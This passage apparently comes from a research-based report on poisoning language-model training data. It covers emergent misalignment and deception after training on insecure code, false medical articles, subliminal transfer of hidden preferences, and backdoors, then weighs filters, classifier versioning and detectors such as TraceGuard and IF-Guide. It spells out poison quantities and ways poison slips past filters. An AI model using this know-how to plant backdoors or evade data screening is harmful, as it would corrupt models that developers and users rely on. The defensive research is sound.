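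The attack needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor, though, which took only 250 documents. In training sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 1,500 of the health answers (25%) were wrong or 4,500 of the code examples (75%) were insecure. A fact-checker that removed half of the wrong answers could therefore be useful. If 30% of a health dataset was wrong, it would reduce the share to about 18%, below the level at which misalignment appeared in this experiment. Other kinds of poisoning work at much smaller shares, so Wang and colleagues don't treat 25% as a safe limit.

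The effect also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports another successful replication with GPT-4o, where insecure code raised the rate of deception by 23.1 percentage points. It also cites a study that found no emergent misalignment when Qwen3-32B trained on insecure code. Most of this evidence comes from synthetic data. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

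Clean data can repair some of the damage. In the OpenAI experiment, 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. A later paper, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), tested models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The second round of training made the models do much better on standard tests, but they sometimes still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original coding data. A developer whose filter missed the flawed code could therefore run standard tests and find almost nothing wrong.

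### False facts in medical articles

One of the fake papers in a study at New York University was about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, according to NYU Langone, the university's medical centre. A toxicity classifier working as intended would not flag such a paper, because its language can be as polite as that of any other journal article.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used training dataset, by replacing a small part of its text with false medical articles. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made models trained on the altered data more likely to repeat medical errors. The fake articles averaged 600 tokens, and the longest training runs used 104.7 billion tokens, so 0.001% of such a run would be about 1,700 articles. Generating 50,000 fake articles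 with a language model cost less than $100.

To measure harm, the researchers had the models complete short prompts, such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. They also tested the models on standard medical benchmarks, which include multiple-choice questions from professional exams. The poisoned models did as well on these as the clean ones, so a developer relying on the usual tests would not have noticed the problem. This isn't very surprising, since the exams cover all of medicine and the poison covered only selected topics.

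Alber and colleagues suspect that many AI safeguards rely too much on "red flag" cues, such as blacklisted words. These cues work tolerably well for abuse, which has a recognisable vocabulary, but they can miss a false statement about a drug because it uses the same words as a true one.

Their own defence checks the facts in a model's output rather than in its training data. GPT-4 breaks a passage into simple claims, such as "aspirin treats headache". The algorithm then looks up each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 medical relationships, and flags those without a match as potentially harmful. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content with an F1 of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five of the flagged passages was harmless.

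A developer could screen training data the same way, but would have to run a large model over every medical document. The filter would also need a fairly complete database of facts. When the researchers tried using the UMLS, a well-known medical vocabulary, it contained only about 11% of the true relationships they checked. A filter that relied on it would have rejected most correct medical claims. Even a good database lacks the latest discoveries, so the filter would treat them as errors until someone added them.

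Even without an attack, training data contains some of the web's vast amount of medical misinformation, as TechSpot notes in its account of the study.

### Number sequences that carry a preference

In the previous examples, an expert could find the error by reading the poisoned text. That isn't possible with subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026.

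The researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls", ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining replies. The student never receives the instruction, but it often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues also looked for the preference in the data. *Subliminal Learning in Language Models* (2025) reports that they could not detect it through human inspection, with classifiers built from language models, or by putting the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them. In an interview for IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Cloud said that nobody knows exactly how the transfer works, but that it seems to involve statistical fingerprints in the teacher's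 output that have no meaning as text.

A little arithmetic shows how such a fingerprint can be strong in a dataset and almost absent from each example. Let p(x) be the probability that the teacher writes the sequence x without the instruction, and p(x | owls) the probability with it. The evidence that x gives about the instruction is

e(x) = log p(x | owls) − log p(x)

Suppose e(x) averages 0.01. A typical sequence is then only about 1% more likely with the instruction than without it, which is far too little to classify that sequence. Over 10,000 sequences, the values of e(x) add up to 100, so the whole dataset is e¹⁰⁰ times more likely with the instruction. A filter that scores one sequence at a time can't use this total. Even a filter that added up the evidence would need the teacher model and a good guess at the instruction.

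Traits can also pass through data other than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed from teacher to student in all eight of the tasks it tested, including writing code, even after fixed rules and then GPT-4.1 as a judge had filtered out references to the preference. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) passed on the habit of agreeing with a user's mistakes. They removed sequences containing numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but about 250 of the remaining sequences were enough to make the student agree with mistakes 94% of the time. They used GPT-2, a small, old model, so this figure may not apply to current models.

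### How fragile is the transfer?

The effect usually depends on a close match between teacher and student. Nature Asia gives the example of a GPT-4.1 teacher with a GPT-4.1 student, and adds that Cloud and colleagues studied only simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees. An outsider who posts numbers on a website is therefore unlikely to influence a model much. The risk is greater for a developer who fine-tunes a model on text written by another copy of the same model.

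Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that even small changes to the data can stop a teacher's bias from transferring to a student. They also found that teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens at only about 5–18% of positions. A student trained only on the tokens at these positions still picked up the bias, while one trained only on the other tokens picked up little or none of it.

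Paraphrasing the prompts mostly suppressed the transfer, even when the biased teacher did the paraphrasing. Mixing the output of two models, Qwen and Gemma, usually suppressed it too, although both had the same bias. A developer could make either change without knowing which bias to look for. Datasets that combine several models' output may already have some protection.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect also depends on the system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of every conversation) used in the test. The researchers fine-tuned a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same system prompt, it mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. With an empty system prompt,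 the rate was about 13%, not far above the 8.9% for a model that had not been trained on the numbers. The effect may therefore be weaker in a live product whose system prompt differs from the one in training, but a developer who tests a model without the system prompt its users will get could miss the effect.

The title of that paper refers to LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

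W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

Here W₀ is an original table of weights, B and A are two thin tables, α sets the size of the change, and r, the rank, is the width of B and the height of A. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1 trains 8,192. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, and concluded that LoRA caused it.

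*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later corrected part of this. When the researchers adjusted the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak at intermediate ranks disappeared, and transfer weakened steadily from rank 1 upward. After training on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. The 87% is close to a worst case, because the researchers reported each student's result at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference.

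LoRA isn't essential either. Penalties that keep a student close to its original weights also strengthened the transfer, and so did more data. Full fine-tuning can pass on the preference too, but it needs orders of magnitude more sequences. Small adapters are therefore riskier than full fine-tuning when the data contains this kind of poison, although some might expect such a limited change to be safer. Developers often use them because they take less compute to train.

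Draganov and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer* that a related kind of poison survived eleven data-level defences. However, Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and language-model judges could often identify the hidden preference by reading the poisoned data. Poison that survives a set of defences may therefore still contain traces that a reader can find with better guidance on what to look for.

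### One hundred poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) tested whether filters could find poison in data that users contribute. The poison was meant to make a trained model reveal other contributors' questions. It looked like ordinary maths tutoring, and nothing in it was private or unsafe. It worked best on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the share of other people's questions that an attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.44%.

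The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried ten filter configurations. Nine used anomaly detectors, which look for text that differs from the rest of the dataset. The researchers ran each of three detectors (CVDD, DATE and SIK) on the requests alone, the answers alone, and both together. The tenth configuration used a language model to judge each example on criteria such as relevance, safety and privacy.

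| Filter and text checked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CVDD, answers | 36.9% | 38.8% | 0.378 |
| CVDD, requests and answers | 13.6% | 14.3% | 0.139 |
| DATE, requests | 2.0% | 40.0% | 0.038 |
| Language-model judge, requests and answers | 1.7% | 4.1% | 0.024 |
| SIK, answers | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.020 |
| The other five configurations | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The paper says that most configurations found no poison, but its results show that only five of the ten found none. Most of the others did no better than guessing. The anomaly detectors flagged 2% of the examples, and flagging a random 2% would have given a precision and recall of about 2%, which is what SIK scored on answers. DATE's recall of 40% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers removed duplicates before scoring, and the figures are consistent with DATE finding two of only five remaining poisoned requests.

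Only CVDD did clearly better than chance, both on the answers alone and on the requests and answers together. It did better on the answers alone, but still missed about three fifths of the poison. One of the judge's criteria was privacy, which the attack targeted, but the judge failed because no single example revealed anything private. The leak happened later, when the trained model answered questions.

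Furukawa and Oprea ran this test on one maths dataset and did not include toxicity or sentiment classifiers. Those would probably have done no better, since polite maths problems contain nothing for them to detect. The result is less informative about poison that stands out from the surrounding data.

### Poison that a quality classifier caught

Some poison stands out even if it contains nothing abusive. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to help the owner of a dataset prove that someone else's model had trained on it. They taught models to give a secret reply to a secret prompt without putting either in the training data. The poison consisted of other texts, computed so that training on them would change the model in nearly the same way as training on the secret prompt and reply.

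The method worked on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters when less than 0.005% of the training tokens were poisoned, and it did not noticeably affect ordinary benchmark scores. The secret was not in the training data, so no word list could have found it there.

Yet an ordinary filter would have stopped the attack. Bouaziz and colleagues ran NVIDIA's ready-made quality classifier, which was not built to detect poison, on the poisoned texts, and it rated all of them low quality. The texts were strings of unrelated words and broken punctuation, which the researchers had not tried to disguise. They add that a perplexity filter would also remove the texts easily, but warn that further work could make such poison harder to notice.

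They don't report how often the quality classifier gave the same rating to clean text. A classifier that rated half the web as low quality could also have caught every poisoned text, but filtering with it would remove far more clean text. Many developers already filter for quality, though, and they would get the protection without any extra filtering. The same filter might well catch the gibberish backdoor from the 250-document study, since each of those documents ended in hundreds of random tokens. It would be much less likely to catch a fluent medical article with one false claim.

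## What happens when the classifier changes, closes or is itself corrupted?

A filter that catches one kind of poison this year may miss it next year, even if the developer's code stays the same. Many developers send their text to a classifier run by another company, which can retrain it or shut it down. Jigsaw has repeatedly retrained Perspective and will close it on 31 December 2026.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI capabilities have evolved and that there is less demand for such a standalone tool. Jigsaw handled requests for access and larger quotas only until February 2026, and it doesn't directly help users move to another tool. Datasets already filtered with Perspective won't change, but from January nobody can run the same filter on new documents or rescore an old document to check why the filter removed it. Developers who add a new web crawl to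 an old corpus will have to filter the new part with a different classifier or refilter everything.

### The review of 241 papers

Perspective was free, responded in about a tenth of a second, and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases for research that used it and found 768 records. Of the 397 papers whose full text they obtained, 229 had used Perspective. Tracing dataset citations added another 12. The first author sorted the papers by hand, with a language model as a cross-check.

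| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---:|
| Baseline to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering pretraining data | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

The filtering category is broader than its name suggests. In the archive of scores that accompanies the review, it includes ToxicChat and a set of about 2,000 Austrian German texts, neither of which is pretraining data. Companies also publish little about their filters, so the figure of 29 is almost no help in estimating how many commercial models were trained on text that Perspective had screened.

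Hartmann and colleagues concluded that Perspective was never fit for the central role it acquired, and that a research field should build and govern its own measuring tools. They based this partly on Perspective's mistakes on dialect, incivility and implicit hate, and partly on how Jigsaw maintained the classifier and how researchers used it.

### The same text with a different score

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since people keep inventing slurs and coded insults. But it gave users no version numbers and said its announcement group could not cover every update.

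Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts. This dataset contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation, and researchers use the prompts to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its makers had scored it with Perspective by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023, the number of prompts above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% drop, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat the figure, but the counts give a slightly smaller one:

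(21,744 − 11,676) / 21,744 ≈ 46%

About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

Some of the largest changes corrected obvious mistakes. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The largest increases were mostly for prompts with unusual compound swear words that the older version had missed. The newer version was therefore probably better, at least on text like this, but users couldn't tell when the classifier had changed.

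HELM, a public benchmark that compared 37 language models, scored each model's replies with Perspective when it added the model and kept those scores. In April 2023, when HELM was less than six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored replies. The share of toxic replies changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank as a result. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place, although its share of toxic replies fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved.

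Updates can also distort comparisons between methods. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had an average worst-case toxicity score of 33.2% in its original paper. Rescoring the same text a few months after the paper was accepted gave 23.6%. Scores for older methods also fell, but by different amounts, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had in the paper.

### What retraining does to a filter

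Write s_v(x) for the score that version v of a classifier gives to text x. A filter with threshold t keeps the dataset

D_v = {x in the corpus : s_v(x) < t}

A change in the classifier can change the filtered dataset D_v even when the corpus, the code and the threshold t stay the same. With a threshold of 0.5, the 2020 version of Perspective would have kept about 77,300 of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts, and the 2023 version would have kept about 87,500.

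The effect at that threshold would be much smaller on ordinary web text, because RealToxicityPrompts includes many high-scoring sentences by design. But the filters that Welbl and colleagues tested on C4 had much lower thresholds, and 28% of the documents scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average prompt score in RealToxicityPrompts fell by about a third between versions. If scores on C4 fell in proportion, a document that used to score 0.14 would now score about 0.09 and pass a filter with a threshold of 0.1. An unannounced update could then return a sizeable part of the corpus to the training set.

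Updating the classifier can raise or lower the share of poisoned documents it catches. If an attacker has worded 500 documents to score just below the threshold, the next version may catch all of them, or it may pass another poisoned batch that the old version would have caught. In both cases, the developer sees only that the filter ran normally.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it every time they add a model. A developer could do the same before each filtering run, including some texts known to be poisoned, and investigate any change in the scores. This takes very few requests compared with filtering a corpus. Saving the score and date for every document also helps, because the developer can then reconstruct the dataset after the classifier is no longer available.

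### One tool for labels, filtering and grades

Researchers have used Perspective to label training examples, filter text and grade the resulting models. If the same classifier does all three, its mistakes can go undetected.

Take an invented chatbot that gives open insults in 10% of its replies and veiled insults in another 10%. A classifier catches 95% of the open insults but only 10% of the veiled ones. The developer filters the training data with it and trains the chatbot again. Open insults drop to 1% of replies, while veiled insults stay at 10%. If the same classifier grades the replies, the measured toxicity is

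before: 0.95 × 10% + 0.10 × 10% = 10.5%

after: 0.95 × 1% + 0.10 × 10% ≈ 2%

The measured rate falls by about four fifths, but the true rate falls only from 20% to 11%. If a classifier trained on different labels had caught 60% of the veiled insults, it would have measured about 7% after filtering, which would have given the developer reason to look further.

Evaluating a filtered model with the same classifier that filtered its training data can also hide false positives. If the classifier over-flags a dialect, the model scores better partly because it has learned to avoid that dialect.

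Hartmann and colleagues trace this loop through some of the field's most influential resources. Perspective scores determined which sentences went into RealToxicityPrompts and which prompts counted as toxic, and researchers then used Perspective to grade the models that continued those prompts. Hartmann and colleagues admit that their account of the loop rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some studies, like that of Welbl and colleagues, avoided the loop by also using human ratings.

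### Four possible replacements

Hartmann and colleagues compared the main alternatives to Perspective and found that none met their requirements for both versioning and a clearly stated definition. The table covers the text classifiers they discuss.

| Classifier | Versions | Definition of harm | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Numbered releases to download | Jigsaw's toxicity labels | Weights, training code and training data |
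| OpenAI's moderation service | A dated version and a "latest" version, both run by OpenAI | 13 fixed categories | Documentation and test results |
| Llama Guard 4 | Weights to download | 14 default categories, which users can rewrite | Weights and a general account of the training data |
| ShieldGemma | Weights to download, in three sizes | Four types of harm, described in the prompt | Weights and a general account of the training data |

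Detoxify is the closest to Perspective in what it measures, so it shares many of Perspective's weaknesses. Unitary's *Detoxify* (2020) is an archived copy of release 0.5.1, which lets a developer cite the exact software behind a filter. However, Hanu, in *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, warns that the copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from the Detoxify library. A developer who records only the name "Detoxify" may therefore be unable to repeat the filtering. The multilingual version covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

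OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists a September 2024 version that users can lock in, as well as a "latest" version that OpenAI can replace at any time. Hartmann and colleagues are therefore not quite right to criticise the service for offering only the latest version. But a locked version lasts only as long as OpenAI keeps it running. OpenAI shut down its previous text classifier, including the numbered version, in October 2025 after six months' notice, according to its *Deprecations* page. The replacement scores text differently, especially outside English. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports a 42% improvement on an internal test of 40 languages. OpenAI plans further upgrades and warns that users who rely on the scores may need to recalibrate.

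OpenAI's moderation service is free but too slow for filtering pretraining data. At the highest rate limit OpenAI lists, 500,000 tokens a minute, processing the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used would take about two years. The service is a realistic option for a few thousand fine-tuning conversations. Outsiders can't check the data it was trained on, because OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes that data only in general terms.

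Llama Guard and ShieldGemma run on the developer's own machines, so a saved copy doesn't change when the maker releases a new version. Their definitions of harm are part of the prompt. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page shows how users can rewrite Llama Guard's categories, for example to narrow the one for intellectual property. However, editing the prompt can change the filtered dataset just as retraining the model can. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* warns that the model is "highly sensitive" to how users word the policy. Hartmann and colleagues object that people version prompts no more carefully than companies versioned their models. Their criticism of common practice is fair, but a developer can avoid the problem by saving the exact prompt along with the weights.

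Neither Llama Guard nor ShieldGemma is an easy substitute for Perspective on web text. *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports Meta's own tests on chatbot replies, in which the model had 69% recall and an 11% false positive rate in English, and 43% recall across seven other languages. The licence also requires anyone who uses Llama Guard's outputs to train or improve a model, and then distributes that model, to begin its name with "Llama". Read literally, this could cover a model whose training data Llama Guard had filtered. ShieldGemma works only in English, and its successor classifies only images, according to Google's *ShieldGemma model card* for the newer version.

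Downloaded weights are the safest choice for a filter that someone else can rerun in five years. A developer who needs Perspective's definition of toxicity will probably have to accept Detoxify's limitations. Developers who want to screen for dangerous instructions never had much reason to use Perspective.

### What a successor would need

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor, of which the following matter most for data filters. Every release should have a permanent version that users can cite. The makers should state what the tool measures and where that definition stops applying, and they should test each language separately. They should also publish the weights, the training data and the instructions to labellers, so that others can trace a bias to its source. No single company should control the tool, and nobody should use it both to label training data and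 to grade the models trained on that data.

Some of the other requirements are harder to apply to a web crawl. The classifier should account for who is speaking and who the target is, but scraped pages often lack this information, and collecting it creates privacy risks. The score should reflect how much people agree that a text is toxic, which means paying several labellers per example. Funding should come from several institutions, so that the service survives if one withdraws. Meta's Dynabench, a platform for testing models, set a precedent for a handover when it moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022.

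Hartmann and colleagues have also published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which they collected between May and August 2026. A developer can run a replacement classifier on the same texts and adjust its threshold until it flags the same share as Perspective did. The two classifiers may still flag different texts, so the developer should also compare their results text by text. Detoxify may agree with Perspective more on this archive than it would on other texts, because about a third of the archive comes from Civil Comments, which supplied training data for two of Detoxify's three versions.

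The requirements are a proposal based on one classifier's history. Hartmann and colleagues didn't build a successor or estimate what one would cost. They acknowledge that their list mainly reflects researchers' priorities and may leave out those of moderators and communities affected by abuse.

They also admit a bias in the evidence. Jigsaw published training data, descriptions of its models and its own bias tests, which gave critics plenty to examine. Closed competitors have attracted less criticism partly because outsiders can't inspect them. A developer who chose the classifier with the fewest published faults could easily end up with one that nobody has been able to test properly.

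Attackers can also target the classifier by poisoning its training data, as Huang, Chang and colleagues showed in *Rapid Poison* (2026).

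## Can poison be found without relying on one content classifier?

A filter built on one classifier fails wherever that classifier fails, whether the cause is ordinary error, an unannounced update or poisoned training data. A developer can add more detectors, or look for signs of poison unrelated to offensive content, such as replies that repeat each other. Researchers have tested several such methods, mostly on small models or on images.

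### Combining three detectors

Suppose three detectors each miss 30% of the poison and wrongly flag 2% of the clean text. If their errors are independent, a filter that removes whatever any of them flags misses only

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

Combining the three detectors also raises the false positive rate to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, because a clean document stays in the dataset only if all of them pass it.

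A majority rule removes a document if at least two of the three detectors flag it. It therefore misses poison that gets past two or all three of them:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

Its false positive rate is only about 0.12%, because two detectors rarely make the same mistake by chance.

A staged filter, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, removes a document only if two successive detectors both flag it. The table applies each rule to the earlier corpus of one million documents, 1,000 of them poisoned.

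| Rule | Poisoned documents removed | Clean documents removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| One detector | 700 | 19,980 |
| Any of three | 973 | 58,749 |
| Majority of three | 784 | 1,183 |
| Two stages | 490 | 400 |

If the detectors' errors are independent, the majority rule does better than a single detector on both measures. The staged rule has the lowest recall, so its first stage should flag more examples. A first stage with 95% recall, followed by one of these detectors, would catch 66.5% of the poison.

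If the detectors make identical mistakes, every rule in the table gives the same result as one detector. Real detectors usually fall somewhere in between. Let b be the share of the poison that no detector of this kind can recognise, and m the share of the rest that each detector misses independently. With k detectors, the any-flag rule misses

b + (1 − b) · m^k

If b is 20% and m is 12.5%, each detector still misses 30% overall, but three together miss 20.2%. Adding more detectors of the same kind could not bring that below 20%.

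Measured results vary just as widely. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ran three existing detectors on 19 poisoned datasets of images paired with text. Against one attack, the detectors caught 100%, 32% and 0% of the poison, so removing every example that any detector flagged would have caught all of it. Against MP-Nav, an attack that keeps each image and its text plausible as a pair, they caught 0%, 0% and 10%. The same rule would have caught at most 10% of that poison and removed at least 23% of the clean examples, because one detector alone flagged that many.

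### Agreement between rankings

TraceGuard itself combines several measurements of the whole dataset. Li and colleagues reason that a small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if the examples reinforce one another, so they must share something, such as a phrase or a false association. Each example may look normal, but the shared pattern can still show up when the method compares examples. It works in five steps:

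1. A fixed pretrained model turns each image and each text into a list of numbers. The method then finds every example's ten nearest neighbours, once by image and once by text.
2. It computes six features. Four of them measure whether an example has the same sort of neighbours in both forms. A photo of a dog with a caption about boats would stand out, because similar photos have captions about dogs. The other two measure how often a phrase recurs in the dataset and whether deleting one phrase would make the text fit its neighbours better.
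3. It ranks all the examples in five ways, using different combinations of the features, and counts how many rankings place each example in the top 10%. Call this count a.
4. It picks a ranking that agrees well with the others and tries removing the top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on, up to 70%.
5. It checks whether many of the selected examples share an uncommon phrase, or whether the feature values drop sharply after a small top group. If so, it may remove that group instead.

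The fourth step lets the method choose how much to remove without knowing how much poison there is. For each fraction p, it calculates the contrast c, which is the average of a inside the selected set minus the average outside it. It requires a contrast of at least 1 and picks the fraction with the highest value of

p · (c − 2)

Each of the five rankings puts 10% of the examples in its top 10%, so *a* averages 0.5 over the dataset. Suppose *a* averages 4.0 among the top 5% and 3.0 among the top 10%. The contrasts are then about 3.68 and 2.78, which give values of 0.084 and 0.078, so the method chooses 5%.

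Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. The best of the three existing detectors removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean examples. In models trained on the data TraceGuard filtered, the attack's success measure was at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks. Which examples were removed mattered more than how many. Against one attack, removing the same number of examples at random left a success rate above 87%, compared with about 4% for TraceGuard.

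Some of TraceGuard's results were worse than its averages suggest. On one dataset it removed 16.2% of the clean examples, and on three others the model trained on the filtered data performed 9.7 to 18.8 points worse on its normal task. Catching most of the poison did not always stop the attack either. Against ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poison, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time after the poison TraceGuard had detected was removed, compared with 1.6% after all the poison was removed.

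Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the method worked. Some could evade it only by weakening their own attack. Changing both the images and the wording of the BadCLIP++ attack cut the method's recall to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%. For another attack, two alternative phrasings were enough to cut recall to 12.7% and raise the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

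Two other results are worrying for large datasets. TraceGuard missed BadCLIP++ poison at all four rates the researchers tested below 5%. On data with no poison, it removed 5–10% of the examples from single sources and 20% from a mixture of sources. Ordinary data also contains repeated phrases and odd pairings, and the method cannot reliably identify a dataset as clean.

All of these tests used images paired with text, and five of the six features compare the two. In a chatbot dataset, the question and answer might replace the image and text, but that would need separate testing.

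### Tracing bad behaviour back to its source

Data attribution starts from the behaviour a developer wants to prevent and estimates which training examples contribute to it. Most methods use gradients and don't require retraining the model. An example's gradient describes how the model's error on that example changes as each parameter changes, and training uses the gradient to adjust the parameters. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one tends to improve the model's predictions on the other.

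Pan and colleagues, whose ToxicChat test showed how many unsafe exchanges ordinary classifiers missed, built a filter called DABUF on this idea. The developer supplies a small target set T that shows the unwanted behaviour. The filter scores each training example z by the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

score(z) = cos(gradient of T, gradient of z)

A score near 1 means the example pushes the parameters in almost the same direction as the target set. The method compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers to save computation, then removes the 100 examples with the highest scores.

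DABUF still relies partly on a classifier. Tracing the model's own outputs to training examples worked poorly for jailbreak data (examples that teach a model to comply with harmful requests), because a long harmful answer consists mostly of ordinary words, which obscure the signal. The researchers instead ran Llama Guard 3 over the training data and had people check the examples it flagged, which numbered fewer than 200. DABUF used the confirmed examples as its target set, so it can find similar poison that Llama Guard missed, but it is less likely to find a kind of poison that Llama Guard missed completely.

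On ToxicChat, DABUF's top 100 included 51 or 52 of the 97 unsafe exchanges, depending on which model supplied the gradients, compared with 46 for WildGuard. On XSTest-Response, WildGuard did slightly better. A Llama model retrained on ToxicChat data filtered with DABUF gave unsafe replies to 86.7% of the 30 test prompts, compared with 90.0% after filtering with WildGuard, a difference of one prompt. The gap was larger for Google's Gemma 2 (66.7% against 80%), but a Gemma model trained without any of the poison gave unsafe replies to 83.3%, so chance or the removal of other examples may explain part of the improvement.

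DABUF's test on gender bias is more interesting, because typical safety classifiers have no category for gender bias. Pan and colleagues mixed 150 biased pairs of biographies and occupations into 10,000 ordinary ones. They used 50 biased answers as the target set, without using a classifier. DABUF's 100 top-ranked examples included up to 67 of the 150 biased pairs, compared with 50 for a general-purpose tool that compares the meaning of texts.

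The researchers then measured how much more often each retrained model recognised physicians in biographies of men than of women. For Llama, filtering with DABUF reduced this gap only from 0.16 to 0.14, while the comparison tool raised it to 0.28. A filter can find many bad examples and still make the model worse if it also removes important good examples.

### Influence on single words

Influence functions are a more careful form of attribution. They estimate how a model's output would change if an example had slightly more weight in training:

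influence(x) = −(gradient of output)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of x's training error)

H is a table that records how the total training error curves as the parameters change. It corrects for the fact that training moves some parameters much more easily than others. A language model's H is far too large to invert exactly, so researchers approximate the inverse.

The standard way of finding the training examples that most influence toxic outputs worked badly in *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model on one billion tokens of web text, removed the examples that scored highest, and trained it again. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Many of the highest-scoring documents contained common words and punctuation that help a model write any sentence, toxic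 or not.

IF-Guide therefore subtracts an example's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text, which cancels much of the contribution from ordinary words. It scores each token separately because a long document may contain only one abusive sentence. It then selects high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of all tokens, giving priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens. The model trains on the whole text but is penalised for predicting the selected tokens.

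The method cut a one-billion-parameter model's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 59.1% to 6.5%. Removing toxic documents with Detoxify reduced it only to 35.7%. The method also made the model worse at ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2. Coalson and colleagues found much smaller losses when they applied the method to models that had already finished pretraining.

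The researchers used Detoxify both to choose the toxic and harmless reference examples and to grade the finished models. When they regraded the replies with a classifier for implicit toxicity, they found that IF-Guide had reduced the rate from 56.3% to 23.0%. This is a 2.4-fold reduction, compared with 9-fold when graded by Detoxify. Implicit toxicity may be harder to remove, but using Detoxify for both steps probably explains some of the difference. IF-Guide still did better than filtering with Detoxify, which left a rate of 41.0% according to the second classifier.

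Computing the scores takes a lot of processor time but may be practical. With a one-billion-parameter model, scoring one billion tokens took 145 hours on a single high-end processor. With a small stand-in model and other savings, it took 7.5 hours, and the tokens the small model picked out worked nearly as well. At that rate, the 550 billion tokens behind the *Deep Ignorance* models would take about 4,100 processor-hours, which a large developer could easily spread over many machines. However, these experiments dealt with toxic text that was already on the web, so they don't show how well IF-Guide would find a planted backdoor.

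### Reversing the meaning of a test

DABUF and IF-Guide need examples of the bad behaviour, but Li (2026), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, tried to find poison without knowing what it does. The method compares each training example's influence on test sentences before and after they are edited to express the opposite opinion. If a film review helps a model recognise praise, its influence should reverse. If a poisoned example teaches the model that any text mentioning James Bond is positive, its influence should stay much the same, because it depends on the name and not on the rest of the sentence.

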